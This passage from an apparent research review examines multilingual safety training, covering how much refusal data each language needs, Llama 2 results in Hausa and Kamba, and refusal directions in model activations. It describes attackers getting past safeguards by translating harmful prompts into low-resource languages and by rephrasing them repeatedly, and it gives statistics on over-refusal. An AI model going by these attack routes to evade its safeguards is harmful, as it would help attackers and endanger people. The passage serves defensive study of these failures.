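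### Global and local harms

The native speakers also labeled each prompt as a global or a local harm. People everywhere recognize a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide, but recognizing a local harm requires knowledge of a particular culture or history. For example, one Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has neglected, so the question invites an argument for discrimination.

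Developers can translate global examples from English, but local ones usually have to come from people who know the country, which makes them more expensive. If global examples also protected against local harms, developers could save much of that expense.

Aakanksha and colleagues trained models on global examples only, local examples only, or both, in the 15% mixture and in the safety-only mixture. For the 15% mixture, the table shows the percentage of harmful answers to prompts written by native speakers. The starting rates, calculated from the reported reductions, were about 26% for local harms and 36% for global ones.

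| Training and test | Global examples only | Local examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, local harms | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| SFT, global harms | 12.7 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| SFT and DPO, local harms | 10.7 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| SFT and DPO, global harms | 12.2 | 8.0 | 12.9 |

Training on global examples alone more than halved local harm, so protection carries over from one kind of harm to the other. Local examples worked even better, particularly with DPO, where they reduced both kinds of harm more than any other data.

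Training on local examples alone also worked better than training on local and global examples together. This is surprising because the paper describes the combined model as trained on both kinds of harm, so the local-only model probably saw fewer safety examples. Perhaps local prompts are more varied, and the model learns more from each one. But there is no obvious reason why adding global examples should make a model worse at refusing global harms. The test sets were large enough that a difference of 3 to 5 points is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts, but it could come from chance variation between training runs. With SFT, the largest difference in either row is only 1.7 points.

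The averages also hide a failure in French, where the model gave fewer harmful answers overall after SFT and DPO but more to prompts about local harms. Aakanksha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may be worse at recognizing local harms than global ones. The true rates for local harms could therefore be higher than reported in every language.

### Thirty sentences per language

The detoxification study by Beniwal and colleagues used the smallest amounts of data. They trained models on neutral sentences, using either all 300 in each language or random subsets of 30, 60 and 90 (10%, 20% and 30%). They conclude that limited data can be effective, especially across languages that a model represents in similar ways.

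This is weak evidence that 30 examples are enough, because even the full 300 sentences made Aya Expanse more toxic on average when they were in English, Chinese or Hindi. The total amount of training also grew with the number of sentences, and the small subsets made the generated text less fluent.

Beniwal and colleagues also report that training on one language worked better than training on all of them together, although the combined set was several times larger. This can't hold for every training language, since the single-language results ranged from a clear improvement to a clear deterioration, but it is another sign that more data does not always help. These models were learning to avoid toxic words, so the results are weak evidence about how many refusal examples a model needs.

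### Forty multilingual examples in ordinary instruction tuning

The most careful experiment on small amounts of multilingual data tested ordinary instruction following rather than safety. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2 to respond to requests such as explaining a theorem. They had 4,640 English examples and machine translations of them into 11 other languages. Each training set included every example once, in one language, so they could vary the mix of languages without changing the size or content.

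They scored each model against another model trained on the full set in the test language. The score was the average result as a percentage, with a win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A score of 50 meant the mixed model was as good as the one trained entirely in that language.

Shaham and colleagues replaced about 40 of the English examples with examples in the other 11 languages, fewer than four per language, and the answers in those languages clearly improved. When they spread the data evenly over all 12 languages, the model matched or beat the single-language models in eight of them, although it was trained on only a twelfth as many examples in each language.

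In a second series of experiments, Shaham and colleagues trained on English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili and held out the other six languages. A few dozen non-English examples again raised the scores, including those in the held-out languages. The researchers then kept the total number of training examples fixed and increased the number of training languages from one to six. The average score in the held-out languages rose to almost 50 with four training languages and then seemed to level off.

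*Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023), another study of ordinary instructions, supports the same conclusion. With the same computing budget, one model trained on several languages did as well as or better than separate models for each language, and a reduced multilingual dataset could be just as effective.

Forty non-English refusals may not be enough to make a model safe in every language, because refusing correctly takes more than following instructions. PaLM 2 had learned to write in all of these languages during pre-training, and it learned how to answer well from thousands of English examples. The few examples in other languages may only have had to show that it should answer the same way there. To refuse correctly, a model also has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Four examples per language can't cover even the 14 categories of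 harm in RefusEU, so the model would have to apply what it had learned about these categories in English. This does not always work, as the 70B RefusEU model still had an attack success rate of 19.80% in Slovenian after training on 2,889 English refusals.

The measures also differ. Shaham and colleagues measured average quality, so a model could fail badly on one request in twenty and still score close to 50. For safety, that one failure matters most, because an attacker can rephrase a request until one version works. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance is still about 5%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why the last few percentage points matter. A handful of examples may produce most of the average improvement and still leave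 enough failures for a persistent attacker to exploit.

Finally, safety training can make a model too willing to refuse, as happened with LLaMA after 2,000 examples. Instruction tuning has no equivalent problem, because a model that becomes more willing to answer in Swahili scores better on ordinary Swahili requests.

The closest equivalent for safety would replace 40 of several thousand English refusals with refusals in other languages. The ChatGPT experiment is the most similar because the model already had extensive safety training, but Deng and colleagues split the new examples evenly across all ten languages and tested no others.

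### What a dose-response test requires

A test of how the amount of safety data affects refusals would have to vary the number of examples in one language at a time, keep the total fixed, hold out some languages, and include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Shaham and colleagues kept the total fixed and held out languages, but did not study safety. Bianchi and colleagues tested both harmless and harmful prompts, but only in English. In their review of papers published up to June 2025, Krasnodębska and colleagues call the assumption that safety learned in a high-resource language generalizes to others "largely untested".

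Suppose a developer wants to know how many Hausa refusals a model needs. The table uses invented figures to show three ways to increase that number from 0 to 300.

| Training set | English refusals | Hausa refusals | Ordinary English | Ordinary Hausa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,000 | 0 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Add Hausa refusals | 3,000 | 300 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 20,300 |
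| Replace English refusals | 2,700 | 300 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Replace ordinary Hausa | 3,000 | 300 | 16,000 | 700 | 20,000 |

Adding the Hausa refusals without removing anything increases the total amount of data, the amount of Hausa and the amount of safety data at once. The effect on the total is small with 300 examples but would not be with 10,000. Replacing English refusals with Hausa ones keeps the amount of safety data constant and shows whether a Hausa refusal helps more than an English one, which is what a developer with a fixed budget needs to know. Replacing ordinary Hausa examples with refusals keeps the amount of Hausa constant and separates the benefit of the refusals from the benefit of more training in Hausa.

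The training sets should be closer together in size at the low end, for example 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 Hausa refusals, because the first few examples may have the largest effect. The run with no Hausa refusals is essential because it measures zero-shot transfer and is the baseline for the other runs. Each larger set should contain the smaller ones, so that any two sets differ only in the added examples. The test prompts should come from a different source than the training prompts and include different ways of asking.

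Every dose also needs several training runs, each with a different random seed and a new random selection of examples. At a dose of 10, a lucky choice of examples could change the result considerably. Suppose that attack success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of *s*. For an average over *k* runs, tested on *M* prompts with a true rate of *p*, the standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M} + \frac{s^2}{k}}.$$

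With *p* = 5%, *M* = 500 and *s* = 1.5 points, the standard error is about 1.8 points for a single run and 1.2 points for five. To be distinguishable, two doses would have to differ by about 5 points with one run each, or a little over 3 points with five. Using the same prompts for every dose would lower these thresholds somewhat, because some of the error would cancel out. Adding more prompts would not reduce the variation between runs.

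For each amount of Hausa safety data, the developer should also test the model in English and in held-out languages such as Yoruba and Zulu. If training on Hausa refusals improves results in all of these languages as much as in Hausa, the model has learned to refuse more in general, and data in another language might have worked equally well. If only Hausa results improve, each language needs its own data. English results could also get worse, particularly when Hausa examples replace English ones.

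The last requirement is a set of harmless prompts in every test language that closely match the harmful ones. Without it, a developer can't tell whether more data taught the model to recognize harmful requests or merely to refuse more often. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates the two:

$$d'_l = \Phi^{-1}(H_l) - \Phi^{-1}(F_l).$$

Here *H<sub>l</sub>* is the refusal rate for harmful prompts in language *l*, and *F<sub>l</sub>* is the refusal rate for harmless ones. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If a model refuses more of everything, both terms rise and *d*′ can stay the same. The value of *d*′ increases only when the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

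In the results of Neuwinger and colleagues for Llama-3.3-70B, described earlier, *d*′ is about 3.9 in English, 3.7 in Yoruba and 3.2 in Dutch if we count every answer that was not unsafe as a refusal and include the over-refusal rates. By this measure, the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests almost as well in Yoruba as in English, and least well in Dutch, where it has the lowest attack success rate. These figures are rough because human raters often disagreed with the labels for harmless prompts.

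Adding Yoruba refusals might mainly make this model refuse more often, which could lower the attack success rate without making the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The training data might also need harmless Yoruba prompts with helpful answers, so a full test would vary the number of those too. Testing seven amounts of refusal data with five runs each already requires 35 training runs for a single language, and combining each amount with three amounts of harmless data would require 105.

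## Safety training in languages the model barely understands

Training a model on refusals in Hausa can protect Hausa speakers only if the model learns from them. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, trained a model on the same safety data in ten languages, and it improved much less in the five languages with little text online. They suspect the cause lies in pre-training. If so, more safety data can do little for a language the model barely knows.

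The study is still the main evidence that added safety data can fail, but it is dated. It used Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model trained mostly on English text.

### Harmful rate and following rate

Shen and colleagues translated harmful English prompts with NLLB-1.3B, a machine translation model, and translated the answers back into English. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into three groups. A harmful answer goes along with the request, a harmless one refuses it, and an irrelevant one is nonsense or misses the point. Two rates summarize the results:

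$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{following rate} = \frac{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}{\text{all answers}}.$$

A refusal counts toward the following rate because a model that refuses has recognized the request. The harmful rate is the share of relevant answers that are harmful. Multiplying the two rates gives the ASR, the share of all answers that are harmful.

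The instructions to GPT-4 defined an answer as harmful if it engaged with the request and stayed on topic, so some answers that contained nothing dangerous probably counted as harmful too.

Shen and colleagues first tested GPT-4. In nine high-resource languages, its harmful rate was 0% to 2% and its following rate was at least 98%. In nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Maori, its harmful rate was 25% to 38% and its following rate was 65% to 82%. These rates correspond to an ASR of about 1% in the high-resource languages and 22% in the low-resource ones.

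### The same data in ten languages

To see whether training could close such a gap, Shen and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a set of English conversations in which people marked the better of two answers from an AI assistant. They translated it with NLLB-1.3B and trained Llama 2 on all the languages together, in equal amounts. The set included high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and low-resource languages (Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Halh Mongolian and Kamba, a language of Kenya).

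The table gives averages in percent. The last row is Meta's own chat version of the model, and Meta did not disclose which languages were in its safety data.

| Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap in points | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT in ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
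| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

SFT lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones, so the gap between them grew from 3.0 to 13.2 points. The paper reports the first reduction as 23.0 points, which does not match its start and end values. The 23.0 figure seems to be calculated from 80.4, the low-resource starting rate, and the other two high-resource reductions have the same error.

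The small gap before training is unsurprising, because the starting model had no safety training and rarely refused in any language.

The size of the improvement follows the amount of text in each language much less closely than the averages suggest. The harmful rate fell by 20 points in Hausa (89% to 69%), as much as in the average high-resource language, and by 12 points in Igbo, but by only 8 points in French (70% to 62%). Kamba hardly changed, going from 74% to 73%. The groups' final rates don't overlap, ranging from 52% to 62% in the high-resource languages and from 68% to 73% in the others.

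When Shen and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters instead of using adapters, the harmful rate in low-resource languages was almost the same, at 70.0%, so the use of adapters does not explain the weak result.

### Harmful answers per hundred prompts

The harmful rate depends on how many relevant answers a model gives, and Llama 2 gave few. Multiplying the harmful rate by the relevant-answer rate for each language, then averaging across languages, gives the number of harmful answers per 100 prompts.

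| Per 100 prompts | Harmful, high-resource | Refused, high-resource | Irrelevant, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Refused, low-resource | Irrelevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.3 | 7.7 | 67.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 | 75.2 |
| SFT in ten languages | 21.8 | 16.0 | 62.2 | 19.9 | 8.3 | 71.8 |
| Meta's chat version | 32.4 | 58.4 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 63.2 |

In the low-resource languages, SFT did not reduce the number of harmful answers. The harmful rate fell from 80.4% to 70.6% only because the model refused about three more prompts in every hundred, most of which had previously received irrelevant answers.

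On the other hand, the ASR gap was negative throughout, meaning that the model gave harmful answers less often in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. But ASR is just as misleading here, since it would imply that Meta's chat training made Llama 2 more dangerous in the high-resource languages. The untrained model ignored most requests, while the chat model understood nearly all of them and refused almost two thirds. GPT-4's gap is large on both measures, so its results do not have this problem.

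The rate of relevant answers is also a poor measure of a model's comprehension before chat training, because a model that has only been pre-trained often continues a text instead of responding to it, whatever the language. Llama 2 gave relevant answers to 26% of the prompts in English, its best language, and to 29% in Kamba. After Meta's chat training, the rates were 89% in English and 36% in Kamba, which is a more believable measure of what the model understands.

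*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answers, instead of having the model write anything. This method can show which answer a model prefers even if the model can't produce a grammatical sentence. Nobody has applied it to the Llama 2 models that Shen and colleagues trained.

Sampling error is also a concern because Shen and colleagues do not report the number of test prompts. With 100 prompts per language, each low-resource harmful rate would be based on fewer than 35 relevant answers, and the 10-point growth in the gap would have a standard error of about 7 points. Using 500 per language would reduce the standard error to about 3 points, and the growth would be hard to dismiss as chance.

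### English alone and Kamba alone

Shen and colleagues also trained models on one language at a time and published full results for English and Kamba. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after SFT.

| Training data | English | Four other high-resource languages | Kamba | All five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 75.3 | 74 | 80.4 |
| English only | 43 | 71.3 | 76 | 79.6 |
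| Kamba only | 79 | 73.8 | 75 | 81.0 |
| All ten languages | 52 | 58.8 | 73 | 70.6 |

The paper reports a low-resource average of 81.6% after English-only training, but its five values average 79.6%. With either figure, the English data had no clear effect on these languages.

English-only training halved the harmful rate in English but lowered it by only 4 points overall in Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the French rate rose. Safety transferred far less than in RefusEU, where training on English refusals removed most unsafe answers in eleven other languages. English data therefore failed to protect high-resource languages as well as low-resource ones. It could matter that the RefusEU models had already learned to refuse, while Llama 2 started without safety training, or that they were trained with DPO and Llama 2 with SFT.

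The Kamba result matters most for a developer's budget. Training on Kamba data did not make the model safer even in Kamba. In the ten-language run, safety in Kamba again improved by only a point, although Kamba had the same share of the data as each of the other languages.

### Why reinforcement learning did worse

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model produces. A separate reward model provides it, and Shen and colleagues trained theirs on the translated pairs of better and worse answers in all ten languages. The language model then learns to produce answers *y* to prompts *x* that maximize

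$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where *R* is the reward and the second term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, the SFT model.

If *R* does not distinguish refusals from harmful answers, this procedure will favor whatever else the reward model scores highly, such as a certain length or style. In the low-resource languages, the reward model scored the better answer higher in only 49.4% of pairs, no better than chance, compared with 63.3% in the high-resource languages. An additional training technique meant to make reward models more consistent raised the low-resource accuracy to only 49.9%.

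Reinforcement learning seems to have gone badly in every language, so its results are weak evidence about low-resource languages in particular. It started from the SFT model and raised the harmful rate from 70.6% to 78.0% in the low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 66.0% in the high-resource ones. English-only reinforcement learning also left the English harmful rate at 60%, compared with 43% after English-only SFT. A useless reward in Hausa explains why reinforcement learning did not help there, but the harmful rate rose at least as much where the reward model worked better than chance.

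### The test with ALMA

Shen and colleagues argue, largely by elimination, that pre-training causes the gap. The safety data were balanced across languages, so an imbalance in safety training cannot explain it, and the main remaining imbalance is in the pre-training text.

Shen and colleagues also ran a more direct test with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 7B further pre-trained in several languages. After the same ten-language SFT, ALMA's harmful rate in the low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2. They take this as evidence that more low-resource text in pre-training reduces the problem.

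However, ALMA had not been trained on additional text in any of the five low-resource languages. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages of training. The first used ordinary text in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English. The second used human translations between English and the other five of these languages, some of them from Flores-200, a collection that covers about 200 languages. Shen and colleagues cite Flores-200 as ALMA's source of low-resource text, but Xu and colleagues used only the parts in these six languages. The version that Shen and colleagues tested had not been through the second stage, according to its description on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models.

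The results are consistent with this reading. The harmful rate was also 2.4 points lower in the high-resource languages (55.0% instead of 57.4%), so the gap was 13.2 points with either model. Even with 500 prompts per language, a difference of 2.4 points in the low-resource average would be about one standard error. Shen and colleagues also do not report ALMA's harmful rate before SFT, so the small advantage could have already existed then. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether pretraining on more Hausa text would make Hausa refusals more effective.

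### How comprehension could limit what data can do

The argument for a limit does not depend on ALMA. If a model can't read a language well enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, more safety examples can only raise or lower its overall refusal rate in that language.

A simple calculation makes the limit precise. Suppose that a model understands a share *u* of prompts in some language and handles all of those correctly. The remaining prompts look alike to it, harmful or not, and it refuses a share *r* of them. Its refusal rates for harmful prompts (*H*) and harmless ones (*F*) are then

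$$H = u + (1-u)\,r, \qquad F = (1-u)\,r, \qquad H - F = u.$$

Safety data can change *r*, but the difference between the two refusal rates can't exceed *u*. If the model understands 30% of prompts, it can refuse 90% of harmful requests only by also refusing at least 60% of harmless ones. A model could reach a low ASR in Kamba by refusing everything, but the less it understands, the more harmless requests it must refuse to reach a given low ASR.

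Xu and colleagues found a limit of this kind in translation. They used COMET, an automatic quality score on which higher is better, to measure how well Llama 2 7B translated from English.

| Training | German | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 43.8 |
| Human translations only | 83.5 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary text only | 84.2 | 83.7 |
| Ordinary text, then human translations | 85.6 | 85.5 |

Llama 2 was already fairly good at German, and training on example translations was enough to make it a good translator. Its Icelandic was very weak, and the examples hardly helped until it had been trained on a large amount of ordinary Icelandic text. The comparison is imperfect because the training set had about 14,000 German examples and only 2,000 Icelandic ones. But training on ordinary text alone nearly doubled the Icelandic score, so the model's poor grasp of the language was probably the problem.

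Refusing may require less knowledge than translating. A model that recognizes only the Hausa word for "bomb" can refuse a request that contains it, though it will also refuse harmless questions about bombs. So the translation result makes the argument plausible for safety, but it doesn't show how much of a language a model needs to know.

### Poor translations and a weak training run

All of the low-resource training data came from a machine translator that probably handles Kamba badly. If the Kamba examples were badly translated, that may be why the model failed to learn from them, and better examples could have worked. Bad translation could also explain the reward model's chance-level accuracy, because a model can't pick the better of two answers if translation has obscured the difference between them.

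*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the quality of the Irish training data affected the measured changes in safety, so the researchers could not fully separate the model's behavior from the effects of the data. A study of content filtering in Singapore, reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that carelessly translated training data made its classifier worse.

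Translation can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4 received prompts from the same collection through the same translator, and gave relevant answers to 65% of them in Kamba and 72% to 76% in the other four languages. Most of the translated prompts must therefore have kept enough meaning for a capable model to follow. The training examples included longer answers, which may have lost more in translation, and Shen and colleagues had no budget for a thorough human check of the labels. A cheap way to test how much translation errors mattered would be to have native speakers correct the Kamba data and then repeat the Kamba-only run.

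The training also worked poorly in English. After SFT in ten languages, the model followed only a third of the English prompts, and it still gave harmful answers to 52% of those. Bianchi and colleagues had made a similar Llama model much safer by mixing a few hundred English safety examples into 20,000 general instructions. Shen and colleagues used only safety-related data, which they acknowledge did little to teach the model to follow instructions. Because their model was so often unsafe even in English, its results in Hausa are weak evidence of what safety data can do in that language.

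### Models too weak to cause harm

A model that can't understand a request in Kamba for bomb-making instructions can't provide them. Every prompt outside the share *u* in the calculation above would therefore get a useless answer, and the limit would apply only where there was little danger to begin with. Llama 2's results are partly consistent with this, since even after chat training it gave irrelevant answers to 63% of the low-resource prompts.

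Poor comprehension creates a real safety problem only if a model can still help in a language while failing to recognize requests it should refuse. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 22% of low-resource prompts and irrelevant ones to 26%, so it could help in these languages. An attacker who speaks only English can use such a model by running the prompts and answers through a translation program.

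But the harmful rate counts only prompts that a model understood well enough to answer on-topic. After safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 70.6% of these prompts, which a complete failure to understand them can't explain. The model may have understood the subject but missed the harmful intent, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway.

Weak comprehension can also hurt people who ask for nothing dangerous. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. More refusals would not fix this error, because it came from a lack of knowledge.

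### Evidence from newer models

No study appears to have repeated these training runs on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Lemofouet and colleagues, who reviewed 50 studies in August 2026, still cite Shen and colleagues for the link between unsafe answers and uneven pre-training.

The closest recent work, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), measured the gap without training any models. It tested three models from 2024 in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. The low-resource languages, with less than 0.1% each, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model refused.

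| Model | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

These are refusal rates, so the remaining answers include garbled ones as well as harmful ones. In the low-resource languages, the models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless prompts, 34 points below their refusal rate for harmful prompts. Under the simple calculation, they must have understood at least 34% of the prompts. The true share is probably higher, because a signal for harmfulness was still detectable inside the models when they failed to refuse. However, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only a weak connection between low-resource prompts and the models' internal representation of safety in English.

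If the models recognize more harmful requests than they refuse, safety data could still help, because they would only have to learn to refuse what they already recognize as harmful. This explanation fits the ChatGPT experiment by Deng and colleagues, in which training with about 15 refusals per language cut unsafe answers by more than half. That result suggests that added data can work once a model knows a language reasonably well, but it doesn't show how well a model must know Kamba for the data to work.

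To find out, researchers could take one recent model and make four versions of it, with and without further pre-training on ordinary Hausa text, and with and without Hausa refusals written by native speakers. Let *A* be the ASR without the further pre-training and *B* the ASR with it, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the versions without and with refusals. The quantity of interest is

$$(B_0 - B_1) - (A_0 - A_1).$$

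It is positive if the same refusals remove more unsafe answers once the model has read more Hausa. The extra reading could also raise *B*<sub>0</sub>, because a model that knows Hausa better can give more useful answers to harmful requests. The researchers would therefore have to report how often each of the four versions refuses harmless Hausa prompts and what share of its answers are irrelevant.

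## How refusal is represented inside the model across languages

Safety data in one language can protect speakers of another only if training changes something that the two languages share inside the model. In detoxification, the shared components may include feed-forward vectors that promote toxic words in many languages. For refusal, researchers have found a shared direction in the model's activations across languages where models already refuse reliably. The evidence conflicts for languages where refusal is weaker, which is where developers most need to know whether a small amount of safety data will have a large effect.

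### The refusal direction

Let *h*(*x*) be the model's internal vector at a chosen layer at the end of prompt *x*, just before the model starts its answer. Researchers collect harmful prompts *H<sub>l</sub>* and harmless prompts *S<sub>l</sub>* in language *l*, average the vectors in each group and subtract:

$$r_l = \frac{1}{|H_l|}\sum_{x \in H_l} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S_l|}\sum_{x \in S_l} h(x).$$

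The result is the refusal direction, which points from the average harmless prompt toward the average harmful one. The product *h*(*x*) · *r<sub>l</sub>* measures how far a new prompt lies in that direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction of this kind largely controls whether a model refuses in English. Because the formula only compares harmful with harmless prompts, showing that a direction affects refusal requires an experiment that changes the activations.

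Researchers compare languages using the cosine of the angle between their refusal directions. It is 1 when the directions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

The angle matters for training data for the same reason that similar internal vectors help detoxification carry over between languages. Suppose that training on English refusals shifts the weights that trigger refusal along *r*<sub>en</sub>, which widens the gap between harmful and harmless English prompts. By the same calculation as for the toxicity neurons, the share of this effect that reaches language *l* is

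$$\rho_l = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_l}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_l)\,\frac{|r_l|}{|r_{\text{en}}|}.$$

If *ρ<sub>l</sub>* is 0.9, a few hundred English refusals could help in that language almost as much as in English. If it is zero, no amount of English data would help the model tell harmful from harmless prompts in that language. These estimates are rough because training can also change the directions.

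### Nearly parallel directions in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. The harmful prompts came from three English collections, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions. For each language, they computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.

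The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. When Wang and colleagues changed the models' activations along the English direction, refusal changed in all the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well. These models evidently do not have a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

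The same models still complied with many harmful requests outside English. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which they measured with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance from prompts of the same kind and *b* its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The score is the average of

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

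The silhouette score is close to 1 when the two kinds of prompts form tight, distant groups and close to 0 when they overlap. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model complied with, followed by the silhouette score, for the five languages with published scores.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% / 0.50 | 9.6% / 0.39 | 0.4% / 0.31 |
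| German | 3.5% / 0.22 | 13.5% / 0.24 | 1.4% / 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% / 0.23 | 14.9% / 0.20 | 3.1% / 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% / 0.24 | 21.0% / 0.21 | 4.5% / 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% / 0.32 | 74.0% / 0.29 | 56.6% / 0.23 |

English has the best separation between harmful and harmless prompts in all three models. If weak separation causes the failures in other languages, a model has to learn to recognize harm in each language but not relearn how to refuse. The shared direction should produce the refusal once the model recognizes the harm.

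Yoruba does not fit this explanation. Llama and Qwen internally separate harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, Chinese or Thai, yet they comply with most harmful Yoruba requests. Yoruba has both the lowest separation and the highest compliance only in Gemma.

The silhouette score may be a poor measure of how well a model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, because it depends on distances in every dimension. Suppose each group of prompts has a standard deviation of one unit in each of 100 dimensions, and the groups' averages differ by four units in only one dimension. The typical distance is about 14.1 within a group and 14.7 between groups, so the score is only 0.04. But a classifier that uses only that one dimension would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.8% of the time.

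### Recognizing harm and acting on it

That last percentage is called the AUC, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect ranking. Aziz and colleagues used it to test whether their three models detect harm in languages where the models often fail to refuse. They averaged activations over ten high-resource languages to compute one direction, then used that direction to score prompts in all 23 languages. The AUC was above 85% in most languages, including several where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts.

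However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so they reached the refusal threshold less often. A model can therefore fail in two ways that look the same from its answers. In the invented cases below, scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 2.

| Invented case | Average score, harmless and harmful | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harmless refused if the threshold falls until 97.7% of harmful prompts are refused |
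|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 and 4 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Language with shifted scores | −2 and 2 | 50% | Under 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Language with overlapping scores | 1 and 2 | 50% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

The model refuses half of the harmful prompts in each of the other two languages, but the remedies differ. In the language where the scores have shifted, the model only has to learn to refuse at a lower score, and training on a few refusals in that language might be enough. In the language where the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, training on refusals alone would make the model reject most harmless requests too. It would need data that teach it to tell the two apart, such as closely matched harmful and harmless prompts with suitable answers, or more ordinary text in the language.

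Aziz and colleagues found that very few examples can correct a shift, at least in a classifier that reads the model's activations. One or two harmful and harmless examples in a low-resource language were often enough to choose a better threshold. Examples in one low-resource language also helped in others. The F1 score penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With Gemma, the classifier's average F1 was 0.912 when the examples came from the test language and 0.908 when they came from another low-resource language. The drop was larger with Qwen (0.843 to 0.792) and much larger with Llama (0.804 to 0.628).

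This does not mean that two refusals per language are enough to train a model. Choosing a threshold sets a single number, while safety training changes a model that may have billions of parameters. When Aziz and colleagues used such a classifier to adjust activations while the models were answering, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts averaged 54.5 points in the low-resource languages, up from about 34 without adjustment. Even with 32 examples of each kind per language, the models were still far from refusing every harmful prompt and answering every harmless one.

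The high AUC values may also overstate how well the models recognize harm. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that differed from the harmful ones in subject and wording, so a direction could separate the two partly by topic. Ifebi and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing only the harmful phrases in each prompt. Classifiers trained on the activations for these matched pairs still reached an AUC of at least 85% in Hindi, Turkish, Indonesian and Swahili. But in Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the later layers, and in Guaraní, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped at every layer.

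The matched pairs are the better test of whether a model recognizes harm, and they suggest that the least-resourced languages need more than a lower threshold. But the pairs were machine-translated, and an error in the one phrase that differs could make the harmful and harmless versions of a prompt nearly identical. Some of the overlap in Guaraní may come from such translation errors.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

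Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the 14-language study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Anastasiia Ivanova repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The last column shows the results when she strengthened the refusal signal by adding the English refusal direction to the model's activations.

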